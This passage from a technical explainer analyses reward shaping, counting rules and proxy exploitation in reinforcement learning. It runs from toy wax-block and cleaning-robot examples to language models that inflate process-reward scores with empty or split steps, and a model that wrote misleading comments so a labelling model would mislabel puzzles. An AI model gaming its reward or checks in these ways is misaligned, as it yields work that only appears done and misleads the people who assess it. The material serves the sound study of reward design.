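With γ below 1, the shaping lowers every Q-value in (s, n) by cn, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. But the shift grows with the count. In the example above, the first event earns 0.99 points, while the fifty-first earns 0.49 because the count is already at fifty. An agent that can't observe n earns less and less for the same step in the same place, and nothing it observes explains the drop.

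Showing the count to a learner that uses a table creates a different problem. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping with Φ = cn has the same effect as leaving the reward unchanged and starting every entry at cn. Each lap raises the count, so the agent reaches entries that start c higher and that earlier laps haven't corrected. It could therefore spend much of its training circling, even though circling isn't optimal. A neural network might do better, since it can apply what it learned at lower counts to higher ones.

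A reward that shrinks as the event count rises can still follow a fixed rule, since only the count changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this kind of rule from one that someone revises during training. It classifies a potential indexed by the state of a reward machine as a fixed function on an augmented state, and the same reasoning covers Φ = cn as long as c stays the same. The framework applies the guarantee only to shaping that adds to the task reward, not to methods that replace it.

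If the designer changes c, each step has to subtract the old potential and add the new one. Suppose there is no discounting, the agent has earned ten credits at c = 2, and the designer lowers c to 1. The potential falls from 20 to 10, so the agent should lose 10 points at that step and the other 10 when the episode ends. If the program uses the new c to calculate both potentials, it skips the first loss, and the agent keeps 10 points it should have lost.

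### Potentials for subgoals

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) uses a potential of the same form as cn. The potential is Φ(h) = η·c(h), where h is the sequence of states the agent has visited so far, c(h) is the number of subgoals it has achieved, and η is a constant that the designer chooses.

They found that giving a high potential only to the subgoal states, instead of using a count, did not work well. The agent loses the potential as soon as it leaves a subgoal, even if it leaves in the right direction. With a count, the potential stays high while the agent moves on to the next subgoal.

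Okudo and Yamada asked people to choose subgoals for a grid of four rooms, a pinball game and a robot picking task. Agents learned more efficiently with their method than with the alternatives they tested, which included randomly chosen subgoals.

Their proof of policy invariance assumes an endless run, so it has no term for the final potential. But their published algorithm runs in episodes and applies the usual formula even on the last step. The agent can therefore finish with up to η points per subgoal, before discounting. It can't earn more by repeating subgoals, because each counts only once and the order is fixed. But skipping a subgoal leaves the agent with less potential at the end, so the shaping could make it reject a good shortcut.

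### Paying back a bonus for exploration

Other designers start with a bonus that already depends on the agent's history and need to keep it from changing which policies are optimal. Such bonuses are common in intrinsic motivation, where the agent earns extra reward for exploring unfamiliar parts of its environment. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) propose leaving the bonus unchanged until the last step of the episode and then subtracting the discounted total of all the bonuses. They prove that this keeps the same policies optimal as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later.

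The final subtraction can be very large. To cancel an early bonus after discounting, the subtraction has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step between the bonus and the end of the episode. In an episode of 640 steps with γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 point on the first step requires subtracting about 615 points on the last. With γ = 0.995, it requires subtracting about 25.

Forbes and colleagues also foresaw that an agent might learn to treat the states it reaches late in an episode as bad, because the loss occurs there. Their normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus, so ordinary steps and the last step both average about zero.

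*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to other schedules for subtracting bonuses. A schedule must subtract every bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent receives it, but it can do so after a fixed delay, for example, or in parts. Shaping with Φ = cn fits this scheme. It subtracts a share (1 − γ)γ^(j−1) of each credit j steps after the event, and if the episode ends with a potential of zero, it subtracts whatever is left on the last step.

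They tested several schedules on DoorKey-8×8, where the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal. The bonus was α for the first visit to a cell in an episode, α/2 for the second, α/3 for the third and so on, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. The bonus shrinks with each visit, but repeat visits still earn credit, and the total has no cap because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

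The bonus can reward an agent for standing still. If the agent has spent n steps in total on its current cell, waiting one more step earns α/(n + 1). According to Forbes and colleagues, waiting also delays reaching the goal by one step, a loss they value at 1 − γ. By this comparison, waiting is never worthwhile with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, but with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995 it is worthwhile for three steps on every new cell.

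The table gives their results for these two settings. Episode length is the average after training, and lower is better. A failed episode ends after 640 steps.

| Reward | Episode length, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Training steps to converge | Episode length, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 2.95 million | 634.8 | Did not converge |
| Bonus, no repayment | 37.3 | 1.46 million | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
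| Repaid at the end | 37.1 | 2.29 million | 634.7 | Did not converge |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 36.4 | 1.67 million | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 | 1.85 million | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 36.9 | 0.87 million | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

In the second setting, the agent without a bonus never learned to reach the goal reliably. The agent with the plain bonus did, but it took about 62 steps, while other agents needed fewer than 40. The extra steps would be consistent with stopping to collect more bonuses on the way.

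In theory, all the repayment schedules have the same optimal policies, but the agents did not learn equally good ones. Forbes and colleagues explain the differences by how soon an agent can learn that the bonus has no lasting value. An agent that repays the bonus after one step may learn this early and lose the guidance. An agent that repays at the end of the episode is guided for longer, but may still be pursuing bonuses when training stops. A delay of ten steps worked well in the second setting. In the first, where the plain bonus did little harm, repayment improved episode length only slightly, and agents on several schedules learned more slowly than those given the plain bonus.

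The advantage did not carry over to a much harder game. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely finds any reward without help. Neither the repayment methods nor a method that gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training did better than the plain exploration bonus.

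Their alternative, ADOPS, estimates the future task reward and the future bonus separately for each action, and adjusts the bonus only where it would otherwise change which action is best. Bonuses therefore don't all have to be subtracted again later, and a bad action can keep some of its bonus as long as it still ranks below the best one. Potential-based shaping can't do this, because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

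ADOPS outperformed both the plain bonus and the repayment methods on Montezuma's Revenge. However, its ideal version uses the true action values, while a real agent has only its own estimates. Early in training, when the agent has rarely found the task reward, those estimates may rank the wrong action highest. The repayment methods don't have this weakness, because they only need a record of the bonuses given.

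## Rewards that count entities: destroying, splitting and relabelling

A designer can easily credit each target only once when a race course has twenty fixed targets. If the agent can make, break or alter targets, the designer first needs a rule for telling old targets from new ones.

A **counting rule** determines what counts as one entity or two, and when an entity is the same one as before. "Reward the agent for each block" is incomplete without such a rule, because it doesn't specify whether half a block counts or whether a block that the agent has destroyed and remade is a new one. An agent can therefore raise the count by doing what the designer wanted, or by making an easier change that the rule treats the same way.

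### One block under five rules

Suppose a workshop contains one 2 kg block of wax with serial number 1, and the designer wants more blocks. The agent can melt and recast the block, cut it in two and glue the halves back together, or give it a new serial number. Each separate piece with a serial number counts as one block.

The table compares five undiscounted rewards. Credit per event gives 1 point whenever a serial number appears that was absent one step earlier. Credit once per identity gives 1 point the first time a serial number appears, except for number 1, which was there from the start. The change in stock count, N(s′) − N(s), gives 1 point when the number of blocks rises by one and subtracts 1 when it falls by one. Potential-based shaping uses the same count as its potential, but sets the potential to zero when the episode ends. The change in total mass gives 1 point for each kilogram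 added to the blocks and subtracts 1 for each kilogram lost.

| What the agent does | Credit per event | Once per identity | Change in stock count | Potential-based, zero at the end | Change in total mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melts and recasts the block, ten rounds | 10 | 10 or 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cuts the block and glues it, ten rounds | 10 | 10 or 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gives the block a new number, ten times | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
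| Cuts the block once and leaves it | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Puts a serial number on a 2 kg stone | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Casts a second 2 kg block from fresh wax | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Two of the once-per-identity results depend on how the workshop assigns numbers. If every recast or newly cut piece gets a new number, the agent earns 10 points. If the recast block gets its old number back, the agent earns nothing. If the piece cut off is always numbered 2, the agent earns 1 point in total.

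Only the last row describes what the designer wanted. All five rewards give it the same value as putting a number on a stone, and only the change in total mass distinguishes it from a single cut.

### Cycles cancel, but one-way changes do not

Melting and recasting the block earns nothing from the change in stock count because it is a cycle, and so is cutting and gluing. After each round, the workshop again contains one 2 kg block. Whatever happens in between, the changes add up to

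N(s_T) − N(s₀)

where s_T is the state at the end of the episode. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of this kind outside a toy problem. The agent proposes recipes for solar cells and earns the change in predicted efficiency from one recipe to the next. Without discounting, an episode's rewards add up to the last recipe's predicted efficiency minus 35, the value that the researchers assigned to the starting state. An agent can't raise this total by alternating between a poor recipe and a good one. But if it ends on a recipe whose efficiency the prediction model overestimates, it keeps the whole error as reward.

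A single cut earns a point in the same way, and the agent keeps the point because it never glues the halves back together. It can then cut the halves, and after ten cuts it has eleven pieces and ten points, as many points as it would earn from ten rounds of cutting and gluing with credit per event. The only limit is how small a piece can be and still carry a number.

The distinction between rewarding events and rewarding a stock is much older than the boat race. In their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* (1995), Russell and Norvig warn that an agent judged by how much dirt it cleans up may bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They say the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder than weighing the dirt. Rewarding the weight of dirt collected would stop the agent from gaining by splitting the dirt into smaller heaps, but it would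 still reward the flow of dirt into the vacuum cleaner. A designer therefore has to choose both which quantity to measure and whether to reward the amount that passes through or the amount that exists.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that may create work for itself if it earns reward for cleaning up messes, and may close its eyes if it earns reward for not seeing any. The second reward depends on a stock, the number of messes the robot sees, so the robot can't gain reward by making messes and removing them, but it can by changing what it sees.

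Course slides from the University of Washington list a large penalty for dumping dirt as a possible way to stop a cleaning agent from making messes to clean up. That penalty would cover only one way of making a mess, and the agent could still knock over a plant pot. If the agent instead earns 1 point for each square it cleans and loses 1 point for each square that gets dirty, however that happens, its reward equals the fall in the number of dirty squares, which is a change in stock.

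Without discounting, rewarding changes in stock makes only the stock at the start and end matter, so an agent with an eight-hour shift could leave the floor dirty until the last hour. The designer can avoid this by rewarding the stock at every step. With a discount factor γ below 1 and a run that never ends, rewarding changes gives the same discounted total, apart from a constant, as a reward of 1 − γ points per step for every entity that exists. This extra reward made Φ(s′) − Φ(s) unsafe for shaping, but the designer wants it when the stock is the objective.

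With discounting, an agent that cuts and glues forever earns about 0.5 points in total, because the second piece exists about half the time. An agent that cuts once and leaves the halves earns 1 point, so it has no reason to glue them.

### The count as a shaping reward

A single cut is harmless if the count only helps the agent learn a different task. Suppose the base reward is 10 points for loading all the wax onto a truck, which ends the episode, and the designer adds shaping with Φ = N. An agent that loads the whole block loses 1 point of potential at the end and receives 9 in total. An agent that cuts the block first gains 1 point for the cut and loses 2 at the end, so it also receives 9. Putting a number on the stone would make no difference either.

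Policy invariance therefore holds even if the agent can easily manipulate the count, as long as the count is a function of the state and the theorem's other conditions are met. The potential doesn't have to measure anything useful, although a poor one can slow learning.

The count must be a function of the state, but it may not be if a program estimates it from a photograph. Suppose the program counts two pieces when the agent arrives in a state, then counts one in the same scene when the agent leaves. The agent gains two points and loses only one, so every visit adds a point. Storing the arrival count and subtracting that same number when the agent leaves would prevent this. The stored count then becomes part of the state, and the credits cancel even if the count is wrong.

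*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes reward shaping for MiniGrid puzzles with three potentials: minus the distance to the nearest goal, the number of open doors, and the number of objects that the agent has picked up at least once. The number of open doors falls when a door closes, so opening and closing a door earns nothing overall. The number of objects picked up can only rise, and the state has to include a record of it. An agent that opens an unnecessary door or picks up an unnecessary object would keep the extra point if the potential were not zero at the end of the episode.

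### The count as the objective

When the count is itself the base reward, potential-based shaping does not help, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If cutting the block is the best way to raise the count, it remains the best way after any such shaping.

The designer can't solve this by using the full potential-based form as the objective. In the table, it gives −1 point whatever the agent does, even if it casts a second block, so every policy is optimal. Leaving out the final subtraction restores the reward for casting blocks, but also the reward for cutting.

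*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a condition under which a substitute reward, or proxy, can mislead an agent in this way. In its example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean, and each room has a true value and a proxy value. The proxy is "hackable" if some set of rooms has a higher proxy total than another set but a lower true total.

A count is a proxy that gives every entity a value of 1. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 3 points and cleaning the kitchen or the hall is worth 1 point each. A robot that cleans the kitchen and the hall has a count of 2 and a true total of 2, so it outscores a robot that cleans only the attic, which has a count of 1 but a true total of 3. A count avoids this error only if, for every k, the k most valuable entities are worth no more than the k + 1 least valuable. A set of similar blocks may meet this condition, but not if the agent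 can cut them and the designer has no use for halves, since two worthless halves then count for more than one good block.

### Counting rules that agents have exploited

The collection by Dharna and colleagues includes several agents that found weaknesses in a counting rule. In one case, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward for each new screen, to encourage exploration. The program stored earlier screens and treated a screen as new if it closely matched none of them. This rule gives credit only once for each screen, using image similarity to decide whether two screens show the same thing.

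The agent soon left the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town because animated water, flowers and walking people kept producing screens that the program counted as new. Peter Whidden, who built the system, raised how much a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Raising this threshold too far would presumably make the program treat separate places as one.

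In another case, an agent changed how a game displayed an entity. A NetHack task required it to travel down several levels and find a character called the Oracle. The agent was credited with success in 40 percent of attempts, far more than the researchers expected, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which caused hallucinations that randomly changed how every monster on the screen looked. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success. No earlier method had found this loophole in the same environment.

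A Minecraft agent earned reward for items it hadn't made. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in its inventory without using up any materials. The reward function counted this as obtaining the item, but the agent couldn't use it for anything. An agent trained this way failed to learn even the steps needed to make a wooden pickaxe.

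The trick became less attractive when an agent already knew how to craft properly. The researchers started from a model that had been trained on the first few minutes of human play and already made basic tools reliably. Real tools lead to further rewards, while a phantom crafting table earns only one. Later rewards can therefore discourage false counting if the agent can earn them only with the real item and has learned how to do so.

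The ACES system for generating programming puzzles had a similar problem with labels. One language model wrote each puzzle, another labelled it with the skills needed to solve it, and the system tried to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model learned to add comments describing simple puzzles as needing complex skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, which filled most of the archive. The researchers then showed the second model only the code.

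### A cleaning robot with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) directly tested a reward for the change in a count. The environment is a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time and must take it to the bin to dispose of it.

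The proxy score is the number of empty or covered cells, as counted by a cheap sensor. It starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true score is the number of units of dirt that the agent delivers to the bin, which can reach 4. Covering a dirty cell takes one action and adds 1 to the proxy score. Picking up dirt also adds 1, even if the agent never delivers it.

Osei first ran two hand-written policies for 40 steps on each of 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and a true score of 0, while the policy that removed it averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The sensor count was therefore almost the same for a clean room as for one with dirt under four rugs.

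Osei's first agent received the change in the sensor count as its reward, plus potential-based shaping. The potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, if the agent was carrying dirt, minus the distance to the bin and then to the next dirt. After 500 episodes, the agent's proxy score was 23 out of 24, compared with 20 for an agent that did nothing. Its true score was 0. It covered dirt twice and delivered none.

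Neither part of this reward could have prevented the result. Rewarding the change in the count stops cycles from earning net reward, but the agent had no reason to take a rug off, so covering dirt was a one-way change like the single cut. The shaping helped the agent find dirt but did not make delivering it more valuable than covering it.

Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt, and another 2 at the last step if it was still carrying some. This agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest delivery. It also reached a proxy score of 23, but its true score was 2 and it covered no dirt.

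| Final run | Sensor count and shaping | With penalties and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 23 | 23 |
| True score | 0 | 2 |
| Times the agent covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Reported rise in proxy score | 2 | 3 |
| Reported cost | 2 | 1 |

The cost in the last row is the number of times the agent covered dirt, plus 1 if it was carrying any at the end. Osei proves that in this environment

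proxy = true + cost

where "proxy" means the total rise in the sensor count. Each unit of dirt that the agent covers adds 1 to the proxy total and 1 to the cost. Each unit it delivers adds 1 to the proxy total and 1 to the true score. A unit that it is still carrying at the end adds 1 to the proxy total and 1 to the cost. Dirt that it never touches adds nothing to any of them. Adding up all four units gives the identity.

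If the training system never let the cost exceed a fixed limit K, the true score would be at least the proxy total minus K in every episode. Osei proposes this limit as future work and did not test it. The proof also depends on each unit of dirt having only one outcome, and Osei doesn't claim it holds in environments where one action can affect several units.

The identity also helps to explain why the penalties work. If λ is the penalty per unit of cost, then without shaping or discounting the agent's total reward is

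proxy − λ · cost = true + (1 − λ) · cost

With λ = 1, the penalised reward equals the true score. With λ = 2, which Osei uses, it equals the true score minus the cost. Osei emphasises that the agent never receives the true reward in training, but the penalised reward contains the same information. To calculate it, the training program must detect every use of the rug, which the cheap sensor can't do. A designer who could detect this could have counted the covered cells as dirty.

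Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Both agents used the same layout and finished with a proxy score of 23, so both scores should have risen by 3 from 20. Osei reports a rise of 2 for the first agent. If that agent was also carrying a unit of dirt at the end, its score of 23 would be right, but both the rise and the cost should be 3. If the rise of 2 is right, the final score should be 22. The second agent's numbers are consistent with one another, but a cost of 1 without any covering means it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Osei nevertheless describes its policy as free of abandoned dirt.

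The penalty for carrying dirt at the end may have been too weak. The agent gains 1 point as soon as it picks up dirt, but it doesn't lose the 2 points until step 40. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, that loss is discounted to less than 1 point if the end is at least 14 steps away. Picking up dirt is then worthwhile even if the agent never delivers it. The neural network also had no input for the time remaining, so its choices couldn't depend on how close the penalty was.

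The study is a single-author preprint that used one layout for both trained agents and had a single final run of each. The second agent differed from the first in its penalties, demonstrations and 300 extra episodes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalties. The demonstrations may have mattered a great deal, because in an earlier version new experience gradually overwrote them and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the agent without penalties.

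### Quantities that a cut leaves unchanged

In the table, replacing the count with total mass removed the reward for cutting. More generally, suppose the agent earns f(m) for having a piece of mass m. Cutting a piece into parts of mass a and b increases the reward if f(a) + f(b) is greater than f(a + b), and gluing them together increases it if f(a) + f(b) is less. For neither to ever increase the reward, f(a) + f(b) must equal f(a + b) for all a and b. If f is never negative, this means f(m) = cm, where c is a constant. A count gives 1 point for a piece of any size, so it always rewards cutting.

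Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, prove a related result for Bitcoin, where computers called miners compete for a fixed reward by contributing computing power. A miner can split its power among several accounts, and several miners can combine theirs. Suppose two miners contribute 2 units each, and one splits its power into two accounts of 1 unit each.

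| Each account's share is proportional to | Miner's share with one account | Miner's share with two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50% | 50% |
| Square root of computing power | 50% | 59% |
| Square of computing power | 50% | 33% |

The square-root rule rewards splitting, while the rule based on squares rewards merging. Under the latter, two miners with 1 unit each could raise their combined share from 33 to 50 percent by merging. Chen and colleagues prove that sharing in proportion to power is the only rule that removes the gain from splitting, never gives a negative reward, distributes the whole reward, treats miners alike regardless of their names, and meets a weak condition against merging. The proof assumes that miners care only about their average reward.

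Testing a rule with a single split isn't enough, because the effect of splitting can depend on the number of pieces. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) includes a game in which a player can divide its votes among false identities. Splitting into two raises its share of the power from 1/2 to 2/3, but splitting into five leaves it worse off than not splitting. In an example from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), each additional name increases the gain. Two data providers whose contributions are both essential each receive half the credit under the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing credit. If one of them appears under two names and all three names are essential, each name receives a third, so that provider gets two thirds. With k names, its share would be k/(k + 1).

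Total mass also ignores the size of the pieces, which the designer may care about. It doesn't reward the agent for cutting a block, but it doesn't discourage cutting either, so the agent may leave a pile of useless fragments. A designer could instead count only pieces of at least 2 kg. The agent could still raise the count by cutting a 4 kg block in half, but the count could never exceed half the total mass in kilograms.

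Rewarding the change in total mass instead of the change in the count doesn't prevent relabelling, because the program still needs a rule for deciding which mass belongs to a block. Putting a serial number on a 2 kg stone earns 2 points when the reward is based on mass, compared with 1 when it is based on the count.

The Alignment Forum entry *diamond maximizer* describes the unsolved problem of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as possible. The goal counts carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, rather than diamonds, and adds up the time each atom spends bonded this way. Cutting a diamond breaks bonds only along the cut, so it slightly lowers the total instead of raising it. For a cube one centimetre wide, about two atoms in every hundred million would stop counting. Destroying a diamond and remaking it also lowers the total, because its atoms don't count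 until their bonds are restored.

This goal still depends on a precise definition of a carbon atom and a bond. The entry accepts any precise definition, as long as it doesn't give a higher score to something we wouldn't recognise as diamond. It also describes the harder problem of how the program would identify carbon atoms if the physics of its world differed from what the designer assumed.

### Identities that the agent cannot issue

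The agent's other tricks depend on its control over serial numbers, so a designer could have someone else issue them. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in networks where one participant can pretend to be many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), shows that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a participant can always do this except under unrealistic conditions. A participant with ten times the minimum resources can pass a resource test under ten names, and if the tests don't all happen at once, it can reuse the same resources for any number of names. But according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure that each participant has only one identity, and in practice this takes manual or in-person checks. Another approach is to make false names unprofitable. A mechanism is "false-name-proof" if no participant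 can gain by using more than one identity, and *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) presents a payment rule with this property. Mazorra Roig (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, points out the importance of the cost of a new identity, which is largely assumed to be zero in this literature and implicitly treated as infinite in ordinary mechanism design.

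If an inspector issued the serial numbers in the workshop, the agent could no longer renumber the block or put a number on the stone. The inspector would have to see all the blocks at the same time, because an agent that presented them one by one could melt and recast the same block between visits. Deducting more than 1 point for each new number would also stop the agent from gaining by renumbering, but the agent would then gain from casting a second block from fresh wax only if that block earned more than the deduction.

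The inspector still needs a counting rule. To give a recast block its old number, the inspector has to know where the wax came from, which may require watching the agent. The inspector must also decide how to number the two halves of a cut block. If each half gets its own number, cutting the block earns a point again, even though the agent has no control over the numbers.

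## Counted steps and claims in language-model training

An agent can increase its reward by cutting a block of wax in two if the counting rule gives each half the same credit as the whole block. A language model can do the same with pieces of its own writing, such as the steps of a mathematical solution or the claims in a biography, which are very easy to repeat or subdivide.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in reinforcement-learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. Since every episode is finite, researchers usually set γ to 1.

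The text can only grow, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and a repeated sentence is not strictly a cycle. The state resembles a count-augmented state because it contains everything the model has received credit for. A reward function could therefore withhold credit for a repeated sentence without extra memory, but only if it can detect the repetition.

### A score for every step

The simplest reward for a mathematical problem depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This success reward doesn't show which step went wrong. A **process reward model** is a separate model trained to score each step of a solution for correctness, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

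Suppose a reward is the sum of the scores for each step in a solution. Five steps that score 0.8 each total 4 points. If the model writes the same solution as ten half-steps and each still scores 0.8, the total is 8. Half of a correct step is normally correct too, so there is little reason to expect its score to halve. Repeating all five steps would also bring the total to 8 if the copies scored as well as the originals. The same arithmetic would apply to rewards for each useful tool call or good turn in a conversation, because the model influences how many there are.

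Without discounting, this sum has the form of potential-based shaping. Each text can be reached in only one way, by writing its tokens in order, so we can define Φ(s) as the total of the scores so far, and each step's score is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But the model keeps the whole total when the episode ends, and shaping with Φ = cn also fails in that case.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such a sum to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model for its time, on the MATH collection of competition problems. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned its score, so the extra 4 points from splitting each of five steps in two would have been worth almost as much as a correct answer.

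In one example, the trained model had to find a term in a sequence of numbers. It began with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", but did none of these things. Those five steps scored 0.93 to 0.98 each, for a total of 4.78. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score adds to the sum. The whole answer's return was 146.42, which would take more than 140 steps even if the final answer was correct.

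The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model may help explain why empty steps scored well. For each step in a sample solution, another language model tried eight times to finish the problem from that point. The step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step does not prevent later steps from reaching the right answer, so the procedure can label it correct even though it contributes nothing.

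### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.8 loses 0.1 points. The total can't exceed zero, so the model can't raise it by adding steps. But the five-step solution loses 0.5 points and the ten half-steps lose 1 point, so the model may be able to raise the total by merging steps or leaving out doubtful ones.

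The second correction, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. Let r_k be the score after step k of a solution with K steps. Step k earns r_k − r_{k+1}, except that step K − 1 keeps its full score and the last step earns only the success reward. The process rewards then add up to

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁

The five-step and ten-step solutions both earn 0.8 points. Under Delta, the sum telescopes like a sum of potential differences, but it leaves the score of the first step, which the model writes itself. Potential-based shaping instead leaves −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt, and the model can't change the prompt.

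This can change which policy is best. Suppose one opening scores 0.98 and leads to a correct answer half the time, while another scores 0.50 and leads to a correct answer 58 percent of the time. With 5 points for a correct answer, the first opening has an expected return of 3.48 points and the second 3.40, so a model that maximizes expected return would choose the opening that is less likely to lead to a correct answer. The distortion is limited because the first score can't exceed 1. The designer could remove it by using r_k as an ordinary potential after step k, with a potential of zero for the prompt and the finished answer.

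Delta also differs from a potential difference in timing, since the reward for a step depends on a step the model hasn't written yet. The training algorithm adjusts each step according to the rewards from that step onwards. Gao and colleagues show that for every step but the last, these rewards add up to the step's own score plus the success reward. For the process scores, the model therefore learns like Knox and Stone's agents with γ = 0, which considered only the immediate reward.

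This leaves a small incentive to keep writing. The model might write another step that scores 0.9 when it could have ended its answer. If the answer is equally likely to be correct either way, the algorithm credits that step with 0.9 points more than it would have credited the ending. Applying Clip before Delta removes this advantage, because a clipped score is never positive.

The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems the model solved after training. For the first column of results, the model always chose the most probable next token. For the second, it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

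| Reward during training | Most probable tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success and summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The result for summed scores is from the end of the first pass through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. The other trained models completed five passes. Clip and Delta clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear that the model learned much from the step scores. When the model chose the most probable tokens, its accuracy was only 0.86 percentage points higher with both corrections than with the success reward alone. For the larger Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the same combination did slightly worse than the success reward by this measure, 76.00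 percent against 76.42, but better with sampled tokens.

Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies on solutions that they had padded by hand. With a fixed penalty per step, solutions with added nonsense steps or a repeated middle step still had a higher return than the original. When the reward was divided by the number of steps, a padded solution could still have a higher return than the original if its last sentence was repeated enough times, because copying a step with an above-average reward raises the average.

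### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Researchers already often use the minimum to choose the best of several finished answers, because one wrong step can invalidate a whole solution. Training on the sum therefore optimises a different score from the one that had worked well for choosing answers.

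Their rule gives every step up to and including the worst one credit equal to the worst score, and gives later steps none. They approximate this by summing the scores after weighting each score r_i in proportion to exp(−r_i/T), with T = 0.1. For scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the lowest gets about 98.7 percent of the weight and the total is 0.307. Splitting five steps at 0.8 into ten half-steps at 0.8 leaves the total at 0.8.

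Three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters were trained on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training of the Qwen2.5-Math models collapsed at step 25, even when the model also received some rewards for correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. With the minimum score, training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

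In one example, a solution began with three planning steps, which scored well, followed by six calculation steps that included errors. Training on the sum of the step scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty calculation steps less likely. The model therefore learned to increase its reward by planning without calculating. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps with headings, describing which identities to use, but never worked out the value. Training on the minimum step score instead made every step in the first example less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

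For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues report average accuracies of 49.3 percent with process scores alone, 48.3 percent with correct-answer rewards alone, and 53.3 percent with process scores plus correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. The first figure appears to be an error, because the five benchmark results listed for that model average 48.3. Most of the combined method's lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 percent and the other two scored 60. On the remaining four, the averages are 45.4 for process scores, 45.3 for correct-answer rewards and 46.0 for the combination. Process scores did shorten training, matching the accuracy of correct-answer rewards on one benchmark in about 30 percent as many steps.

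The next table compares the rules on four answers. It leaves out any reward for a correct final answer and sets Clip's threshold at 0.9.

| Rule | Five steps at 0.8 | Ten half-steps at 0.8 | Five steps at 0.8, then five empty steps at 0.9 | One empty step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Clip | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
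| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

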